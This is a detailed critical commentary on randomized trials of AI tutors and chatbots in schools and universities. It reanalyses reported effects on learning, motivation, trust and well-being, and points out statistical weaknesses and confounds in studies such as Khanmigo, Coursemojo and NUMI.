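Walker and colleagues write that the tutor "produced a significant gain on practiced material" under the three-in-a-row rule. On the test question that matched the first exercise, 40.2% of students with AI were right, against 37.0% of those without. Oreopoulos and colleagues more cautiously call this difference marginally significant (p = 0.065). It equals about 0.07 SD, and the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 6.5 percentage points. On both practiced questions together, the gain is about two points per question and further from significance. The review's table is more accurate than its text, because the table describes an improvement on one practiced item but not on the broader measure of learning.

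The word "significant" may come from a different test in the paper, of whether the effect of AI depended on the rule for moving on. On the practiced questions, students with AI scored two points lower than those without it when they could move on freely, and two points higher under the three-in-a-row rule. The difference between these two effects is significant (p < 0.05), but neither effect is significant on its own.

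Averaged over the two rules, the AI made no difference, with a confidence interval of about two points either way. Students with both the AI and the rule scored the same on the practiced topic as students with neither, but spent almost twice as long on the first exercise.

The result might still understate how much a tutor like this can help. Practicing a topic on NUMI without AI or the three-in-a-row rule raised the share of correct answers by only about five points, so there was little learning for a tutor to improve. The website was also slow early in the week, which probably hurt the AI group most because they exchanged more messages with it. Under the three-in-a-row rule, the AI group's advantage on the first practiced question was 4.5 points in the Thursday and Friday sessions, when the website ran smoothly, and 2.6 points in the earlier ones, though neither figure is statistically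 significant.

The advantage was also larger on the topics that Oreopoulos and colleagues class as more difficult (5.9 points) than on the easier ones (zero). It is unclear what these labels measure, because students without AI got 44% of the test questions right on the "difficult" topics and only 30% on the "easier" ones. If the labels do reflect difficulty, the result would fit the idea that a tutor mainly helps students who are stuck.

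### Schools that chose Coursemojo

Coursemojo gives sixth-graders questions about the texts their English class is reading and feedback on their answers. In Tennessee, Schechter and colleagues found that students in schools with Coursemojo scored 7.5 points higher on the state test than similar students in schools without it. The researchers and the review both round this to eight. In Texas, the researchers found a difference of 10.5 points.

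The Texas gain is larger in points but smaller in standard deviations (SD), because scores on the Texas test are more spread out. One SD is about 62 points in Tennessee and 150 points in Texas, so the gains are 0.12 SD in Tennessee and 0.07 SD in Texas. The Texas report also highlights a pass rate of 70% in the Coursemojo schools, against 60% in the others. If every student had gained 0.07 SD, a 60% pass rate would have risen only to about 63%. Either students near the pass mark gained much more than everyone else, or part of the difference is due to chance.

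Texas students also took a second reading test, NWEA MAP, which many American schools use to track progress during the year. Walker and colleagues report no significant difference on it. In their summary for Coursemojo, Schechter and colleagues write that Coursemojo users did better on both tests, but they give MAP scores only for students in special education. Evidence for ESSA's *Coursemojo (Mojo)* lists a gain of 0.16 SD on MAP without stating whether it is significant. It also lists a gain of 0.11 SD on the state test, while Schechter and colleagues' summary gives 0.07 SD.

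Oddly, a difference of 0.07 SD was significant but one of 0.16 SD in the same schools was not. With only two schools using the product, common statistical methods can make a result look far more certain than it is. If schools typically differed by 0.08 SD for reasons the researchers cannot measure, comparing two schools with 11 others would give a standard error of about 0.06 SD, and a gain of 0.07 SD could easily be chance.

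The schools that used Coursemojo also differed from the others before the studies began. About 40% of students in the Tennessee schools with Coursemojo were economically disadvantaged, compared with about a quarter in the other schools. According to *Classroom Supports*, a Michael & Susan Dell Foundation page, the Texas classrooms that used Coursemojo started the year behind others in their district.

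Even after adjusting for poverty and earlier scores, schools that use Coursemojo may differ from others in ways such as having more enthusiastic teachers. A district may also give its weakest schools extra coaching in the same year, and schools that have just had an unusually bad year tend to recover somewhat with or without a new product. These factors would make Coursemojo look more effective than it is. The results could instead understate its effect if schools with many poor students would otherwise have fallen further behind.

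In Tennessee, the result seems to depend heavily on adjustments for differences between the groups. Schechter and colleagues also report scores by how often students used Coursemojo. The most frequent users scored 9.5 points above the comparison group, the middle group scored about the same as it, and the least frequent users scored about 8.5 points below it. Weighted by the number of students, these differences average roughly zero, not 7.5, probably because the breakdown uses raw scores. If so, students in the Coursemojo schools had no higher raw scores than the others, and the whole advantage comes from the adjustment. Adjusting may be right, since the Coursemojo schools had more poor students, but the result then depends on how well the adjustment was done.

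The breakdown also gives little support to Schechter and colleagues' claim that frequent use caused higher scores. Students who are often absent use Coursemojo less and also miss lessons. In Texas, students who used it for more than 12 weeks scored 67 points above those who used it less, more than six times the estimated effect of having Coursemojo at all. Most of that gap must come from differences between the students.

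### A lab session with Learn Your Way

The trial by Heldreth and colleagues had the smallest sample and found the largest effect. Walker and colleagues count 58 high school students in the trial. The students studied neuroscience from either a digital textbook or Learn Your Way, which adapts a textbook's content to the student and adds quizzes, feedback and review prompts. Those who used Learn Your Way scored higher at the end of the session and again three to seven days later. Judging from the p-values, the gain was about 0.5 standard deviations and barely significant.

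The trial also compared a package of features with a plain textbook so, as Walker and colleagues note, it cannot show which features produced the gain. The quizzes alone could have helped students remember the material, whether or not an AI wrote them. A textbook with ordinary quizzes would have been a fairer comparison for anyone deciding whether the AI is worth having.

### Two years with Khanmigo

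Khanmigo is a tutoring chatbot within Khan Academy, a practice website. It asks guiding questions and withholds answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the two together in 18 middle schools from 2024 to 2026. The students were behind in math and already had small-group remedial lessons for 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those lessons on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other math software without an AI tutor.

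Grades with Khan Academy gained 0.062 SD more per school year on the MAP math test than grades without it, a difference just short of significance at the 5% level. The difference was 0.020 SD in the first year and 0.084 SD in the second, when students practiced more, though the change between years could be due to chance. Khan Academy used each student's MAP scores to choose exercises, so the practice may have suited that test unusually well. Results from the state test, which was not used to choose exercises, were not yet available.

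The trial cannot separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of Khan Academy, because students got both. Oreopoulos and Low compare their results with an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, by Eames and colleagues. The gain per hour of practice was 0.0072 SD in the trial. In the earlier study it was 0.0047 SD on average, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms where students turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The gains with Khanmigo are therefore about what Khan Academy might produce by itself. However, the comparison is indirect and involves different students, and the trial's estimate is imprecise, so Khanmigo could still have contributed something.

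Most students tried Khanmigo but seldom used it. Oreopoulos and Low examined records for 563 students in the second year and found that 96% had sent it at least one message. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practiced, and in 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and another 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts. Only 14.5% contained a math question or a step of reasoning. Some of the rest had nothing to do with math.

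The program may still be good value. It cost about $15 per student per year because the remedial lessons already existed, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. But on this evidence a school would mainly be paying for well-organized practice.

It is unclear why the review leaves this trial out. The paper by Oreopoulos and Low and the NUMI paper by Oreopoulos and colleagues have consecutive numbers in the National Bureau of Economic Research's working paper series, and other copies of both are dated August 2026, after the review's cut-off. The review still includes the NUMI paper, perhaps because Walker and colleagues had seen an earlier draft. It therefore covers a single class period with an AI tutor in Hamilton County, but not two years with another tutor in the same district.

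### The effect of offering a tool and the effect of using it

The second-year gain of 0.084 SD is the average effect of offering the program. It covers all students in the trial whose grade was assigned to Khan Academy, including those who had caught up and left remedial lessons. Oreopoulos and Low kept those students in the analysis because dropping them would have removed many of the most successful students and made the program look worse than it was.

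In the second year, students were in the remedial lessons for only about 60% of the terms in the analysis. If the program did nothing for students once they had left, the whole effect must have come from that 60%:

effect of taking part ≈ effect of the offer / share taking part ≈ 0.084 / 0.6 ≈ 0.14 SD

A superintendent deciding whether to offer the program to whole grades should expect about 0.08 SD, because some students will leave the lessons, as some did in the trial. The parent of a child who will be in the lessons all year might expect 0.14 SD, but that figure is too high if the students who left kept some of the benefit.

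"Taking part" here means being in the lessons, not talking to Khanmigo, so the same division cannot be used to estimate Khanmigo's own effect. The division works only when an offer has no effect except through the use being measured, and students could clearly learn from Khan Academy without messaging its chatbot. The median student wrote to Khanmigo in 17% of exercises with mistakes. Dividing 0.084 by that share would give about 0.5 SD, more than the usual effect of human tutoring, but it would attribute to Khanmigo everything students learned by practicing without it.

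### Is low use the reason the effects are small?

Khanmigo could be a useful tutor even if the trial didn't detect a benefit, because students used it so little. Suppose consulting it after every mistake would raise a student's scores by 0.3 SD a year, roughly the average for human tutoring programs, and that the benefit is proportional to use. A student who consulted it after 17% of mistakes would gain only about 0.05 SD. The trial could easily miss an effect that small, but its results would look much the same if Khanmigo taught students nothing.

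Low use is itself a useful finding for schools, because students had free access to Khanmigo, lesson time set aside for practice, and a teacher in the room. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo. Struggling students may not know what to ask, or may prefer to guess again. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to step in during practice without waiting for a question.

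Having people encourage students to use a tool may not achieve much either. Robinson and colleagues (2026) studied an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools, in another trial missing from the review's tables. Students used the tutor for only minutes a week, even with dedicated time for it. Encouragement from human tutors added one to four minutes a week, and reading scores did not improve.

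That is unsurprising for such a small increase. Four extra minutes a week add up to 2.4 hours over a 36-week school year. If an hour with the reading tutor raised scores as much as an hour of math practice did in the Khanmigo trial, the gain would be about 0.017 SD. Without a pretest, a trial would need more than 100,000 students to detect it reliably. The result shows that it is hard to get students to use an AI tutor more, but it provides little evidence of how much they would learn if they did.

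The NUMI trial is better evidence on that question, because its tutor stepped in after a mistake without being asked. Under the three-in-a-row rule, students with AI went through an average of 2.3 step-by-step explanations in one class period, and 42% typed at least one message about the math. A week later, they had gained only about two percentage points per question on the practiced topic, which could be due to chance. Low use therefore cannot be the only reason that the effects in these trials are small. A tutor that steps in automatically might achieve more over a whole year, but students used NUMI's for just one class period.

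## Which features of an AI tool make a difference?

Of the single features in the review, choosing each student's next problem to suit their progress has the best evidence. In a five-month trial in Taiwan, it raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.15 SD. The evidence on hints, delayed help, study advice and pictures comes mostly from trials with fewer than 250 participants, which could easily miss an effect of that size.

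In March, Walker and colleagues favored tutoring chatbots over general-purpose ones. They no longer do, and they now put more weight on the content of the help, but the two new trials they cite are not strong evidence against their earlier view. The German trial of study prompts found no significant difference, which does not count as a conflict under the review's own rules. In the American trial of hints and immediate answers, both groups used purpose-built software that drew on course slides, so the trial did not compare it with a general-purpose chatbot.

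### Answers or hints?

In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 American college students online, whose average age was about 32. The students worked through 13 tasks on the multimedia principle, the idea that people learn better from words with pictures than from words alone. One group got the correct answer and an explanation after every attempt. The other group got encouragement and a hint first, and the explained answer only if they were still struggling after a second attempt. On a test immediately afterward, the first group averaged 11.2 points out of 20 and the hint group 10.4, after adjustment for a pretest, a gap of about 0.27 SD. The hint group scored lower even though they felt more encouraged and more independent.

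Students can learn much more from an explained answer than from a bare one. Suppose a student multiplies out 3(x − 2) = 12 as 3x − 2 = 12 and gets x = 14/3. If a chatbot replies "x = 6", the student knows only that they went wrong. If it also shows the step 3x − 6 = 12, they can see that they forgot to multiply the 2. With a hint such as "check how you multiplied out the bracket", they have to find the mistake themselves. They may learn more that way, but they may learn nothing if they don't find it.

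Blasco and Charisi's comparison of step-by-step reasoning with solutions alone supports giving explanations, as does older research. Van der Kleij and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis of 40 studies, cited by Cao and colleagues, found that explanations produced larger gains than correct answers alone. Blasco and Charisi also compared a direct chatbot with a Socratic one, which teaches by asking questions. Walker and colleagues report that students engaged more with the Socratic chatbot but found it less helpful.

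The hint group in the American trial may have done worse because they saw fewer explanations. Students in the other group got an explanation on every task, even when their answer was right. Students in the hint group who were right the first time got praise and advice instead. Judging from how often the hint group resubmitted answers, they saw the full explanation on only about two of the 13 tasks. A fairer test of hints would show everyone the explanation in the end and vary only whether a hint came first.

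Cao and colleagues suspect that some students rushed past the hints to reach the answer. Students in the hint group made three or more attempts on more tasks, and students who did so tended to score lower. But students who found the material hard would also have needed more attempts and scored lower, even if they didn't rush.

In the Turkish math trial, a chatbot with hints and teacher-supplied solutions avoided the loss that an unrestricted chatbot caused. This is compatible with the American result. Walker and colleagues compare the immediate answers in the American trial to what a general-purpose chatbot would give, but students there had to attempt a task before they saw its answer. Turkish students could ask the unrestricted chatbot for the answer straight away, and its answers were often wrong.

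The learners, stakes and tasks differed too. The American participants earned $15 whatever they scored and had no course exam to prepare for, so they had less reason to puzzle over a hint than a teenager practicing for school. They were also learning to recognize good and bad uses of a principle, and a clear explanation may be enough for that. The Turkish students were learning to solve math problems, which takes practice.

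### Should students try first?

If making an attempt protects learning, students should do better when AI help comes after some independent work. Two trials compared no AI, delayed AI and AI at any time. Walker and colleagues describe the trials' results as inconsistent because only one found a significant benefit from delay, but average scores on later tests follow the same pattern in both trials.

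| Trial | No AI | Delayed AI | AI at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Spain (out of 8) | 5.25 | 5.11 | 4.03 |
| Data science, United States (out of 10) | 5.70 | 5.67 | 4.75 |

In the reading trial, *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026), 105 university students read three texts about social media and answered questions on them. For the delayed group, software decided whether and when to unlock a chatbot for each text. The researchers had trained the software on simulated students, rewarding it for unlocking the chatbot after a student had struggled and penalizing it for unlocking too early. On a later test without AI, the delayed group did significantly better than the group with unrestricted access, but no better than students who had no chatbot.

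The delayed group may have done well mainly because they used little AI. About 43% of them never used the chatbot, and the group averaged 2.5 requests per student, compared with 11.3 in the unrestricted group. The experimenter had strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever they could, so the unrestricted group may have relied on it more than they would at home. A few students noticed that wrong answers unlocked the chatbot, and one admitted being tempted to get questions wrong on purpose.

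The difference is also less certain than it looks, because Rotter and colleagues ran only nine sessions and gave everyone in a session the same kind of access. If differences between sessions accounted for 5% of the variation in scores, the 105 students, at about 12 per session, would provide about as much information as 68 students assigned individually. The difference between delayed and unrestricted access would then be borderline significant.

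The data science trial took place in a 2023 graduate course at the University of Michigan. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, had 97 students find the mistakes in a program and write a hint for its author. Some worked alone, some could see a hint by GPT-4 at any time, and some saw GPT-4's hint only after writing their own, which they then revised. The revised hints were the best. About 45% of the hints by students who worked alone identified none of the mistakes, compared with 25% for students who could see GPT-4's hint at any time and 12.5% for those who saw it only after writing their own.

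Students wrote better hints with AI, but this doesn't mean they had become better at debugging. The course's final test didn't establish whether they had. A misprint in the syllabus led some students to think the test was optional, and Singh and colleagues compared only 55 students. The gap between delayed AI and AI at any time was about half a standard deviation. With groups of 15 and 20 students, it would have needed to be nearly 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant.

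Together, the two trials suggest that delay might prevent some of the harm from unrestricted AI, but neither suggests that delayed AI is better for learning than no AI. In the German trial by Fischer and colleagues, however, students who could use a textbook-based chatbot from the start did better than those who had to wait ten minutes. The wait was the same for every student, so some may have waited long after they needed help and others may have had help before trying anything.

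Rai and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether AI should offer help to students who have not requested it. In their trial, 90 American programming students used the same tutor, which either stepped in when they seemed to be struggling or waited for a question. Walker and colleagues report no significant difference in learning. The question matters for products such as the redesigned Khanmigo, but a trial with 90 students split evenly would probably miss any difference smaller than about 0.6 SD, so the result is weak evidence on whether the redesign will work.

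### A one-minute wait and a human label

Even a short wait for feedback might change how people work. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, gave 148 adults an online tutorial in making pictures with code. At four points, an AI commented on their programs after a wait of either five seconds or a minute. Those who waited a minute wrote programs that were 0.55 SD more complex, although they spent no more time on the task. The pause may have given them time to think.

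Walker and colleagues describe this as better "code quality", which is too generous. A script scored the programs for features such as the number of shapes, colors and loops, and a program can have more of these without being better. The study had no unaided test, so it can't show whether the wait helped anyone learn. A longer delay made no significant difference to German students' essays in a trial by Meyer and colleagues (2026).

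Morris and Maes told a third group, who also waited a minute, that the feedback came from a human teaching assistant. In fact it came from the same AI model with the same instructions, though the comments varied with each person's code. Participants who believed this, or were unsure, spent 28% longer on the task than people who knew the feedback came from AI. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes.

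It also leaves out the 23 of 50 people who did not believe the label. Those 23 wrote shorter and less complex programs than people who had waited just as long for feedback labeled as AI. People who believe such a claim may already be more trusting or more interested in the task, so comparing only believers with the AI group is no longer fully random. With everyone included, the label probably made little difference on average. A teacher who passes off AI comments as their own would take a risk for an uncertain benefit.

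### Does the content of the guidance matter more?

Fütterer and colleagues (2026) tested whether general advice makes a chatbot more useful. They had 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 study physics or English with GPT-4o. One group got prompts about why the material was useful, another got prompts about study strategies, and a third used the chatbot as normal. According to Walker and colleagues, neither kind of prompt significantly improved interest, effort or knowledge, and the strategy prompts made the material seem less relevant.

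The prompts did not significantly increase students' use of study strategies either. The trial suggests that a chatbot can't easily persuade 13-year-olds to study differently, but it does not test whether studying differently would help them learn more. If the three groups were equal in size, comparing any two would also probably miss a gain smaller than about 0.44 SD.

Walker and colleagues point out that teachers provided guidance on the actual problems for the successful Turkish tutor, while the German prompts left the teaching content unchanged. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but no trial in the review directly compares the two kinds of guidance.

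A much larger study, released in November 2026, too late for the review, makes the idea more credible. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, with technical support. The study covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and math. The researchers randomly chose which classes would introduce their tools immediately and which would wait a term. Compared with each class's results in earlier terms, exam scores rose more in the classes with AI than in those that waited, by 0.26 SD when each class counted equally and 0.32 SD when each student did. Students took the exams without AI, usually on paper with a supervisor in the room.

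The confidence interval for the class-level gain runs from 0.02 to 0.51 SD, so the benefit could be tiny or large. The trial can't show which features produced the gain, because instructors built practice tutors, role-play exercises, simulations and guides to course materials, and the average class combined three teaching functions. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer, which fits the idea that trying first helps.

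Li and colleagues credit the gains to letting instructors design the tools, but the study had no comparison group of classes using a tool designed by someone else. Instructors may also have put extra effort into teaching during the term they launched their own tools. The result is still a good reason for schools to involve teachers in setting up a tool, although the university instructors had a research team to support them and got far more help than most schoolteachers would.

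### The order of problems

The Taiwanese trial tested a narrower change. Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used a Python course with ten modules, each with a bank of 40 practice problems at four levels of difficulty. One group got problems in a fixed order. For the adaptive group, software chose the difficulty of each problem as follows:

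1. Before a module, the software estimated how well the student would do at the start, how well they could eventually do, and how fast they would improve. It used a survey, data from a pilot study and any results from earlier modules. Because the estimate was uncertain, it kept many possible combinations of these three numbers, each with a probability.
2. The student worked on a problem until they solved it, with a chatbot available for help. A language model then analyzed their code and chat. It counted serious attempts, ignoring trivial edits such as added spaces, and judged whether the student had tried to understand the problem or just asked for the answer.
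3. The software raised the probability of the combinations that best fitted this behavior. For example, a student who solved a hard problem in one serious attempt was more likely to be a fast learner.
4. It simulated many possible sequences of difficulty levels for the next few problems and picked the sequence that should lead to the best performance. The student then got a problem at the first level in that sequence.
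5. After the student solved it, the software updated its estimate and planned again.

Chung and colleagues gave both groups the same lectures, problem bank and chatbot, so the choice of problems was the only planned difference that could explain the adaptive group's higher exam scores. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, but selective dropout is unlikely to explain the result because the researchers found no significant difference in dropout between the groups.

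However, the adaptive group's problems were harder on average, not just ordered differently. Chung and colleagues doubt that this explains the gain, because harder problems did not significantly raise exam scores in their pilot study, but that analysis had only 28 students. The trial is good evidence that adapting the problems helped. But it had no group with a simpler adaptive method, such as one that considers only whether answers are right, so it can't show that a language model is needed.

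Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group seems to have gained by spending more time and making more attempts on them. By contrast, NUMI's three-in-a-row rule made students do many more problems without improving their later scores. Students in the adaptive group also asked better questions of the chatbot, though both groups used the same one. Problems at the right level may give students more reason to seek an explanation.

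Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The difference between these effects could be due to chance, judging from their p-values. The result is still hopeful, because in Sierra Leone and at Middlebury College the stronger students seemed to benefit more from AI. A fixed sequence may suit an average student reasonably well but leave a beginner stuck.

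### Pictures and planning aids

Taneja and colleagues (2026) had 124 people with a biology major study meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, using a chatbot with text and images, a chatbot with text alone, or a searchable textbook. Walker and colleagues report that people learned more from the chatbot with images than from the text-only one, but not significantly more than from the textbook. People who used the text-only chatbot scored lowest, yet people found both chatbots easier and more engaging than the textbook.

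Meiosis is hard to picture from words because it involves chromosomes pairing up and moving apart. Images might matter less for a topic such as the causes of a war. For a school that already has a good textbook, the comparison with the textbook is more useful, and it gives no clear reason to buy either chatbot.

Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an aid for planning programs with 20 students. All of them wrote plans with feedback from AI, and some also traced what their plan would do, step by step, before writing any code. Tracing led to shorter plans with clearer goals but did not significantly improve the programs that students then wrote without AI. With so few students, only a very large improvement would have been statistically significant.

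In the table below, confidence means how likely it is that a larger trial would find a similar result.

| Feature | Studies | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining answers | Blasco and Charisi | Better performance than with bare answers | Moderate, because older research agrees |
| Hints before answers | Cao and colleagues; Bastani and colleagues | Worse than immediate explanations in one trial; better than an unrestricted chatbot in the other | Low |
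| Independent work before AI | Rotter and colleagues; Singh and colleagues; Fischer and colleagues | May prevent harm from unrestricted AI, but one trial favored immediate access | Low |
| Help without a request | Rai and colleagues | No significant difference | Low |
| Waiting for feedback | Morris and Maes; Meyer and colleagues | More complex code in one trial; no significant effect on essays in the other | Low |
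| Labeling AI feedback as human | Morris and Maes | No significant benefit after correction | Low |
| General study advice | Fütterer and colleagues | No significant gain over an ordinary chatbot | Low |
| Tools designed by instructors | Li and colleagues | Gain of 0.26 to 0.32 SD at universities | Moderate for the whole package, low for any one feature |
| Adaptive choice of problems | Chung and colleagues | Gain of 0.15 SD over five months | Moderate |
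| Adding images | Taneja and colleagues | Better than text-only AI, but not significantly better than a textbook | Low |
| Tracing a plan before coding | Jain and colleagues | No significant improvement in programs | Very low |

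## Does AI change motivation, trust and well-being?

Students often find it easier or more enjoyable to study with AI, but their feelings don't reliably indicate how much they learn. When students had to answer a question themselves before consulting AI, they trusted the AI less, although it is unclear whether they became better at judging it. In two short trials, tools built for emotional support improved some aspects of college students' well-being. One trial measured depression, anxiety and stress, and found no significant effect on them.

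### What students liked and what they learned

In the English trial of note-taking, many students preferred the method that taught them less. *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2026) used two short history passages, on apartheid and the Cuban missile crisis. Every student studied one passage with only a chatbot. For the other, 184 students took notes without the chatbot and 160 took notes with it available. Three days later, they all took a surprise test.

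The first group averaged 4.9 out of 12 for comprehension on the passage they took notes on, and 4.0 on the passage they studied with the chatbot. For remembering facts, they averaged 10.8 and 8.8 out of 20. Both gaps are about 0.4 standard deviations. But the same students enjoyed the chatbot more and thought it helped them more, and 42% preferred the chatbot while 27% preferred notes.

Kreijkes and colleagues describe that 42% as "most students", but it is less than half. The exact percentages are also doubtful, because the published counts for the two groups add up to 410 students and only 405 took part in the study. Both groups are listed as having 48 students with no preference and 18 who were unsure, which looks like a copying error.

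In the second group, half the students preferred combining the chatbot with notes, and only 16% preferred the easier option of using the chatbot alone. The group also learned slightly more with the combination, even though about a quarter of them had notes that largely matched the chatbot's text.

The students who found the chatbot helpful may have been partly right. The test covered only the two passages, but 90% of students asked the chatbot for background or a fuller explanation at least once, including one who wanted to know Nelson Mandela's life story. The students may have learned things that the test did not measure.

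Gardella, Prather and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast and Forgettable* that an easier task is not always more enjoyable. In their study, 22 student programmers worked on Python tasks for 20 minutes with a human partner and 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A week later, the students repeated the tasks alone.

| Average | With a human partner | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the tasks (out of 100) | 74 | 88 |
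| Mental demand (out of 100) | 43 | 20 |
| Time pressure (out of 100) | 50 | 21 |
| Effort (out of 100) | 45 | 22 |
| Change in mood (7-point scale) | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Change in energy (7-point scale) | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| Score alone, a week later (out of 100) | 72 | 67 |

Copilot could solve every task if a student pasted in the instructions, so it unsurprisingly reduced the workload. One participant described doing this without thinking about the task. Yet students felt happier and more energetic after working with another person, and slightly less so after working with Copilot. Walker and colleagues cite this study to support their finding that AI can improve students' experiences, but mention the better mood with a human partner only in their table.

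The five-point gap a week later is not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a 17-point disadvantage for Copilot to a 7-point advantage, so the study provides little evidence either way. No students first practiced the tasks alone, so the study also can't show whether Copilot is better or worse for learning than having no help.

*AI-Supported Data Analysis Boosts Student Motivation and Reduces Stress in Physics Education* (Henze, Lademann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 student teachers in Cologne analyzed data from pendulum experiments with either Excel or ExperiMentor, a chatbot that gave hints but withheld full solutions. The chatbot group reported more enjoyment and thought their method was more effective, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they learned. In a preprint with the same title, Henze, Bresges and Becker-Genschow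 (2024) describe the learning test as 18 multiple-choice questions that students answered before and after the exercise.

A study with 50 participants would probably not detect a difference in learning smaller than about 0.8 SD, unless pretest scores explained much of the variation in final scores. Excel is also a weak comparison for enjoyment, because a tool can easily be more enjoyable to use.

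Another German study suggests that students may enjoy getting help whether or not it comes from AI. Becker and colleagues (2025) gave 273 ninth-graders a physics problem with either a chatbot, a series of increasingly explicit hints or a page from a digital textbook. According to Walker and colleagues, students with the chatbot or the hints found the work less mentally demanding and felt more enjoyment and hope than those with the textbook page, so a school might get much of that benefit from a printed sheet of hints.

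Degen and colleagues (2025) had 65 German trainee teachers refine a research question with a chatbot for five minutes. Those who used a Socratic chatbot felt more supported in thinking critically and independently than those who used an ordinary one. This is encouraging for the Socratic design, but the trainees may have felt more supported without thinking any more critically.

### Why is satisfaction a poor test of a tool?

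Students judge a way of studying partly by how easy it feels, and Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that students underrate the value of the effort that note-taking requires. The survey's timing may have made this worse, because students rated the chatbot right after using it, three days before they were tested on what they remembered.

The trials also show no consistent link between satisfaction and learning. Students in England learned less with the tool that more of them preferred. Students in Cologne learned about the same amount, though the study was too small to be sure. Students who used Google's Learn Your Way enjoyed it more and learned more. A principal who knows only that students like a product can't predict whether it will help them learn.

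People can misjudge how much AI helps them even while they are using it. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes an experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues (2022) in which 79% of participants preferred programming with Copilot. They saw it as a useful starting point, although it did not make them faster or more successful.

Enjoyment can still matter if it affects how long students keep working. Suppose a student learns ten facts an hour by taking notes and eight with a chatbot, but will take notes for only one hour a week and enjoys the chatbot enough to use it for two. The student would learn 16 facts a week with the chatbot and ten with notes. Kreijkes and colleagues limited study time to between 10 and 15 minutes per passage, so their trial could not detect this benefit.

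Evidence on whether AI makes students work harder is mixed. In a trial by Meyer and colleagues (2024), German students who received AI feedback on an essay felt more motivated and revised more than those who received none. In the 2026 trial by Meyer and colleagues, students found immediate AI feedback more motivating than teacher feedback, but they did not spend longer revising or make more edits. Liu and colleagues found that people persisted less after AI help ended. Students' motivation can also fall when only their teachers use AI, as it did in the Turkish trial of a teaching chatbot.

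Schools can measure persistence by checking whether students still choose to use a tool in the tenth week of term, which is more direct than a satisfaction survey. If they do, their interest is probably more than novelty. The school would still need to test them without the tool to find out whether they learned from the extra time.

### Does answering first lead to better-judged trust?

Students rarely challenge a chatbot openly. In the English trial, students questioned whether the chatbot was trustworthy in only six of the 4,929 prompts, though some may have had doubts they didn't type.

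Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026), in *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, tested whether classroom rules could make students more skeptical of AI. They randomly assigned American undergraduates in a visual analytics course to one of three rules for using AI in class exercises. One group had to work out their own answer before consulting the AI. A second could consult it at any time but had to check its output against course materials, and a third could use it however they liked. The AI was a small language model that ran on students' own computers. The researchers chose it because it was useful but made enough mistakes that students would need to check its work.

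The analysis covers the 42 students who completed all three surveys. At the end of the course, the average credibility score, adjusted for starting scores, was 5.65 in the answer-first group, 6.22 in the checking group and 6.60 in the unrestricted group. Only the gap between the answer-first and unrestricted groups is significant. Part of that gap probably reflects growing trust in the unrestricted group, whose average score had risen by the middle of the course while the other groups' averages had fallen.

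Lower trust is an improvement only if students reject wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a chatbot gets eight out of ten answers right. A student who accepts everything accepts two wrong answers. A student who becomes suspicious and rejects five answers at random will, on average, reject one wrong answer and four right ones. A student with well-judged trust would reject only the two wrong answers.

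The study can't show whether students moved toward that ideal, because Islam and colleagues measured what students thought of the AI, not whether they caught its errors or learned more. The credibility score also included students' willingness to rely on AI, so students in the answer-first group may partly have been describing the rule they had just followed.

Students' written comments are similarly hard to interpret. Some students in every group, including the unrestricted one, said they had become more careful. But one student in the checking group seemed to conclude that if a small model makes such serious mistakes, bigger models must be even worse. The opposite is generally true, and a student who believed this might distrust a better tool.

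A more direct test would give students a mix of correct and incorrect AI answers and count how many of each they accepted. Measuring whether trust changes how hard students work would also help. In Morris and Maes's labeling experiment, presenting AI feedback as human had no significant benefit.

### Can AI improve students' well-being?

Both of the review's well-being trials tested purpose-built tools on university students, so they provide little evidence about children or ordinary chatbots.

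Cachia and colleagues (2025) tested Flourish, an app that combines AI coaching conversations with emotion check-ins, activities and reflections. In their six-week trial of 486 undergraduates, some students used the app while the others had only the support already available to them. Walker and colleagues report that Flourish improved students' resilience and sense of belonging and reduced loneliness. It also helped them maintain positive moods and, on some broader measures, well-being. It had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress, negative moods or students' confidence in their ability to do academic work (academic self-efficacy).

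A trial with 486 people could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.25 SD, so Flourish may still reduce depression or anxiety slightly. The trial also doesn't show how much the AI contributed to the improvements, because the comparison group wasn't given a similar program without AI. Students might have benefited just as much from setting aside time to reflect or doing the activities on paper.

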